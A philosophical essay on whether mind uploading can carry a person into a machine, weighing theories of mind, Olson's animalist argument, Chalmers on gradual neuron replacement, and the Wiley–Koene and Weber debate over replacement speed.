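Suppose the customer's old body wakes up after the procedure, remembers everything and behaves normally. LaBossiere would say that if the transfer worked, this is no longer the customer. But someone whom the company had only scanned would behave the same way, so anyone who believes in transfer has to say what has left the body. An old body with no mind in it wouldn't prove a transfer either, because copying the mind and wiping the brain would have the same result.

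Eric Olson's *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism* complicates this with an imagined case. The British Wittgenstein Society has a scan of Wittgenstein's brain from shortly before his death in 1951, and wants to create a replica to answer questions about his work. It doesn't want Wittgenstein himself, because the questioning might traumatize him and he has suffered enough. The Austrian society has the same scan, but wants Wittgenstein himself back to attract foreign visitors. Olson can't find anything the Austrians could do differently from the British to get Wittgenstein rather than a replica.

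The words "transfer" and "copy" can hide this problem. In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2016) prefer to ask whether a procedure preserves personal identity. They think "transfer" wrongly suggests that something moves through space, and that "copy" is ambiguous between copying data and creating somebody else. But LaBossiere's handover seems to need something that moves, and what that could be depends on what a mind is.

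### What could move, according to each theory of mind

LaBossiere discusses the main theories of mind in his essay on ghosts and in his essays on the film *Ex Machina*, in which a programmer tests an android named Ava. On the simplest materialist view, a person is their body, so bodily death ends the person. He suggests that a materialist could still believe in ghosts if the mind persisted as a material object, such as ectoplasm or a fine cloud. Such a ghost would have a better claim to be the dead person than the company's robot does, because part of the original person would have left the body.

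In *Ex Machina Other Minds III* (2026), LaBossiere considers the identity theory, on which each mental state is a specific state of the central nervous system. If this is the only correct theory, no machine without a human nervous system can have a mind. He adds that machines could have their own identity theory, on which their mental states are states of their processors. The robot would then have a mind, but not the customer's mind, which would be identical to the nervous system that the company left behind. LaBossiere rejects the identity theory, citing arguments by Saul Kripke and by David Lewis, who imagined a Martian who feels pain although he has hydraulics where humans have neurons.

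Substance dualism, the view that the mind is an immaterial thing connected to a body, suits the idea of transfer best. A soul could leave the brain and enter the robot, as in possession. LaBossiere says that most scientists and philosophers reasonably reject this view for lack of evidence, but he sees no special reason to think an immaterial mind less likely in a machine than in a human body.

This only shows that a robot could have a soul, but the customer needs it to have the customer's own soul. A scanner records the arrangement of neurons, and it is unclear why a soul would follow the recording. An essay in The New Atlantis compares uploading to a voodoo priest capturing a soul and imprisoning it in a doll, but unlike the priest, the company doesn't claim to have a method for capturing a soul. The company also couldn't check whether the soul had transferred because, as LaBossiere points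 out, intelligent behavior might show that a machine has a mind, but it wouldn't show that an immaterial substance was present.

Property dualists believe that mental properties are not physical, but they don't believe in a separate soul. In one version, epiphenomenalism, the body causes mental properties, which themselves cause nothing. LaBossiere compares the body to a sparkler and the mental properties to its sparks. He thinks a machine with such a mind would be no more strange than a human with one, though he doesn't find the theory very plausible for either. His comparison also suggests that nothing would transfer in an upload, since a second sparkler gives off its own sparks, however similar they are to the first one's.

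### The functional ghost

LaBossiere thinks functionalism is a plausible account of machine minds. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal relations to outside influences, other mental states and behavior. Pleasure, for example, might be the state that cat videos cause and that makes people watch more of them. LaBossiere compares this to computers with Intel and AMD processors, which are physically different but can both run Windows. A robot could therefore have the same kinds of mental states as the customer without any neurons.

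This leads to what he calls a "functional ghost". If a person is, crudely, a set of functions, and those functions survive the body's death and can still affect the physical world, then the dead person could continue as a ghost. The functions might need a computer, a house or a mechanical shell to run on. LaBossiere thinks this would be reincarnation, because he defines a ghost as having no new permanent body. A ghost might avoid reincarnation by existing in a field of energy or in a signal broadcast across space.

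LaBossiere doesn't raise the copying problem for functional ghosts, but his own comparison implies it. The Intel machine and the AMD machine can run Windows at the same time, so two robots could do the same with the customer's functions. The two resulting functional ghosts couldn't both be numerically identical to the customer. A broadcast makes the problem worse, because any number of receivers can pick up the same signal. Running the functions on a new machine also fails the disk test, since the functions could start there without stopping in the brain.

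Functionalism is a theory of what it takes to have a mind, and it doesn't imply that two beings with the same functions are the same person. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines a twin who duplicates him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same functional organization and, he thinks, the same kinds of conscious states. But if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. A functionalist can therefore believe that the robot is conscious, and feels exactly as the customer did, without believing that it is the customer.

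One could reply that the person is the pattern itself, like the novel in Goldwater's comparison. Olson objects that people change, for example when they fall asleep and wake up, but a pattern can't. If chairs arranged in a square are moved into a circle, the square pattern doesn't become circular; the chairs just stop having it. So a person could at most be a particular thing that has the pattern, which leaves open whether that thing can get into a computer.

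### The animal that stays behind

Olson thinks that problems about duplicates are only symptoms of the real trouble with uploading. His main argument would apply even if nobody could ever make a second copy:

1. People are material things.
2. A material thing can continue to exist only if some of its matter carries over from one moment to the next.
3. No matter carries over from the brain to the computer in a scan-and-copy upload.
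4. So nobody can survive by being scanned and copied into a computer.

He supports the first premise by pointing out that we can see and touch each other, and that the thing in the mirror looks like an animal exactly our size. The second premise allows a thing to replace all its matter, as animals do by eating and breathing, but not all at once. You can't send a shoe or a dog by telegraph, because the message carries only information. If the customer is an animal, that animal stays where it is, whether or not the scanner harms it. The company's computer was never a microscopic embryo.

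This seems a stronger objection to uploading than LaBossiere's, because the possibility of a bodily duplicate doesn't threaten it.

Critics of the bodily view usually appeal to transplants. If surgeons moved your cerebrum, the upper part of the brain, into another body, many people think you would go with it, but the animal would apparently stay behind. For *When Armchair Philosophy Becomes Reality*, The Philosophers' Magazine asked seven philosophers about a proposed head transplant. Lynne Rudder Baker suggested calling it a body transplant, while Olson thought it would be a brain or head donation, which sounds more like giving someone a kidney than moving a person.

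Olson's description is hard to accept if the recipient wakes up with the donor's memories. In *The Transplant Intuition as an Argument for the Biological Approach*, Muñoz-Corcuera (2023) replies by using our understanding of brain death to argue that either we should reject the intuition about transplants, which suits the bodily view, or the psychological view can't account for what matters in survival, even though doing so was one of its main attractions.

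Even if the intuition is right, it does little to help the insurance company. A transplant moves the brain, as someone might move a disk from one computer to another, but a scan leaves the brain in the skull. If people are brains, they have no more chance of being uploaded than if they are animals.

Olson thinks the best defense of uploading may be that things have parts in time as well as in space. The customer's childhood would then be a part of the customer, much as a hand is. If we add that any collection of things makes up a further thing, there is an object consisting of the customer until death and the robot afterwards. This object is material, and it gets into the robot without any matter moving there from the customer. But by the same reasoning, there is also an object consisting of you until midnight and your neighbor afterwards, and its survival would be no comfort to you if you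 were going to be shot at dawn.

So the defender has to explain why the first object is a person when the second isn't. Olson suggests that each stage of a person must have a selfish reason to care about later stages, and he tests this with an imagined kidnapping. The kidnappers scan him harmlessly, create a computer person from the scan, and let him choose whether they torture him or the computer person. If scanning preserved what matters, a selfish Olson would be indifferent, but he would much rather they tortured the computer person.

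The example is less convincing for the customer, who has no surviving body to favor over the robot. Olson answers that what matters shouldn't depend on whether somebody else exists, which resembles the complaint about the technician in Leeds. He admits he isn't very confident about this part of his argument.

### Replacing the brain a little at a time

Olson's second premise leaves open one way for a person to get into a machine, because a material thing can survive the gradual replacement of its parts. LaBossiere mentions personal identity and the cybernetic replacement of the body as a typical topic for speculative philosophers, but his essay on body hacking is about the ethics of replacing parts. He thinks people have a right to replace an eye with an LED light, even though this would be foolish and morally wrong. He assumes that the person with the light is the same person who had the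 eye, which leaves open whether the person would also stay the same if the replaced parts were neurons.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that models a few neurons at a time until a simulation predicts their firing exactly and then overrides their output. Chalmers describes a similar procedure in which tiny robots attach themselves to neurons, learn to simulate them and take their places. The processing might happen in the skull or in a computer connected by radio.

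Chalmers first asks whether consciousness would vanish suddenly, fade out or stay. If it vanished suddenly, some tiny replacement, perhaps of a single neuron, would have to extinguish it, which seems very unlikely. If it faded, people's experience would shrink, perhaps to black and white, while they behaved normally and insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that anyone could be so out of touch with their own experience, so he concludes that consciousness would probably stay. A biological theorist of consciousness could answer that a part that only imitates a neuron's output would keep the person talking normally, whatever happened to their experience.

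Chalmers then argues that the person would survive. Suppose that surgeons replace one percent of Dave's brain each month for a hundred months:

1. At every stage, the person after the next replacement is the same person as before it.
2. If this is true of every stage, then the person at the end is Dave, because identity is transitive.
3. So the person with the wholly artificial brain is Dave.

Anyone who rejects the first premise has to say either that some small replacement ends Dave's life, or that survival is a matter of degree and Dave slowly dies. Chalmers replies that the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains might then be killing us too. He also thinks that if Dave stays conscious throughout, a single stream of consciousness connects the beginning to the end, which is very good evidence that Dave has survived.

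Gradual uploading is the best candidate for a transfer that LaBossiere could hope for. One mind stays active while its material changes, and nobody needs to start a second mind from a file at any stage. Chalmers is "reasonably confident" that people could survive gradual uploading, though he would hesitate before an instant upload that destroyed his brain.

### Whether the speed should matter

Wiley and Koene argue that this preference for gradual replacement is a mistake. They compare gradual replacement with scanning a frozen brain and building an artificial one from the data, assuming that both methods produce the same artificial brain, down to the atom. They then link the two with an imaginary third method, which replaces every neuron in place at the same instant.

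Instant replacement and scan-and-copy differ mainly in how far each neuron's function moves. Even an artificial neuron that takes over in place sits some ten to a hundred microns from the original, so the function still crosses a gap. Over billions of neurons, these gaps add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometers. Wiley and Koene see no reason why a person should survive a move of microns but not one of meters.

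Instant and gradual replacement differ in speed. Even a hundred-day procedure would have to replace about 10,000 neurons every second, and a one-day procedure about a million. Wiley and Koene think it would be arbitrary to pick a rate at which survival suddenly stops. They also think it makes little sense to say that a faster procedure would produce a blend of the old person and a new one. They conclude that people survive all three procedures or none of them.

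Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, replies that the speed of replacement matters for ordinary objects. If a garage replaces your car's worn parts over the years, you still have your old car, but if it scraps the car and builds the same model from new parts, you have a new one. Weber explains this by immanent causation, in which a thing causes its own later states. A new part has to work alongside the old ones for a while before it becomes an established part of the thing.

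He illustrates this with an object of a hundred parts, in which each new part takes three units of time to become established. After ten units, the number of established parts depends on the rate of replacement:

| Parts replaced per unit of time | Established parts after ten units |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97 |
| 5 | 85 |
| 10 | 70 |

If someone replaces all hundred parts at once, no established parts remain to cause the next state. Weber concludes that gradual uploading changes a single brain from organic to artificial, while instant uploading destroys the original brain and replaces it with another.

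Wiley and Koene could still say that there is no exact rate of replacement at which the old brain stops existing. Weber accepts that there may be borderline cases, but cars have them too, and nobody concludes that a car survives having all its parts replaced in an afternoon. Wiley and Koene are right that borderline cases don't prove a difference between slow and fast replacement. But Weber has an independent reason to think that they differ, at least for material things. That reason applies to persons only if they need the same continuing "hardware" to survive, so someone who thinks that any reliable cause of psychological continuity is enough can ignore it.

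Gradual replacement may also give the customer less than the policy promised. According to *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, transhumanists want artificial brains partly for longevity, since these wouldn't decay as ours do and their owners could back them up. But someone with an artificial brain in an otherwise ordinary body can still die of heart disease. Weber notes that on the usual bodily view, a person could survive the gradual replacement of their brain because the rest of the organism stays alive. On that view, though, moving the artificial brain into a robot before the heart failed would only be another organ donation. The surgeons would have to replace the rest of the body too, and Olson would deny that an animal could become a machine.

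Backups would bring back the copying problem, and so would the tiny robots if they sent their data on each neuron to a second machine. But if Weber is right, a second machine would not threaten the customer's identity, because the customer would be the one whose brain had changed bit by bit and the other would be a copy.

### Nobody to upload

LaBossiere's last possibility is that the Buddha was right and there is no self. In that case, he says, you can never upload yourself.

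The view that there is no self differs from the view that the upload fails. On Olson's view, the customer dies and doesn't wake up in the robot, so the customer has lost something and has good reason to want a refund. If there is no self, nobody persists from Monday to Tuesday even in ordinary life. The scanner therefore doesn't end a self that would otherwise have continued, and the robot lacks the customer's self only because the customer never had one.

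Buddhist philosophers commonly describe what we call a person as a stream of physical and mental events, each helping to cause later ones. One could still ask whether the robot's thoughts continue the customer's stream, and the answer might depend on what kind of causes connect them. But there would be no further question about whether the customer had moved into the robot. Someone who really believed this would have less reason to fear the scanner or buy the insurance.
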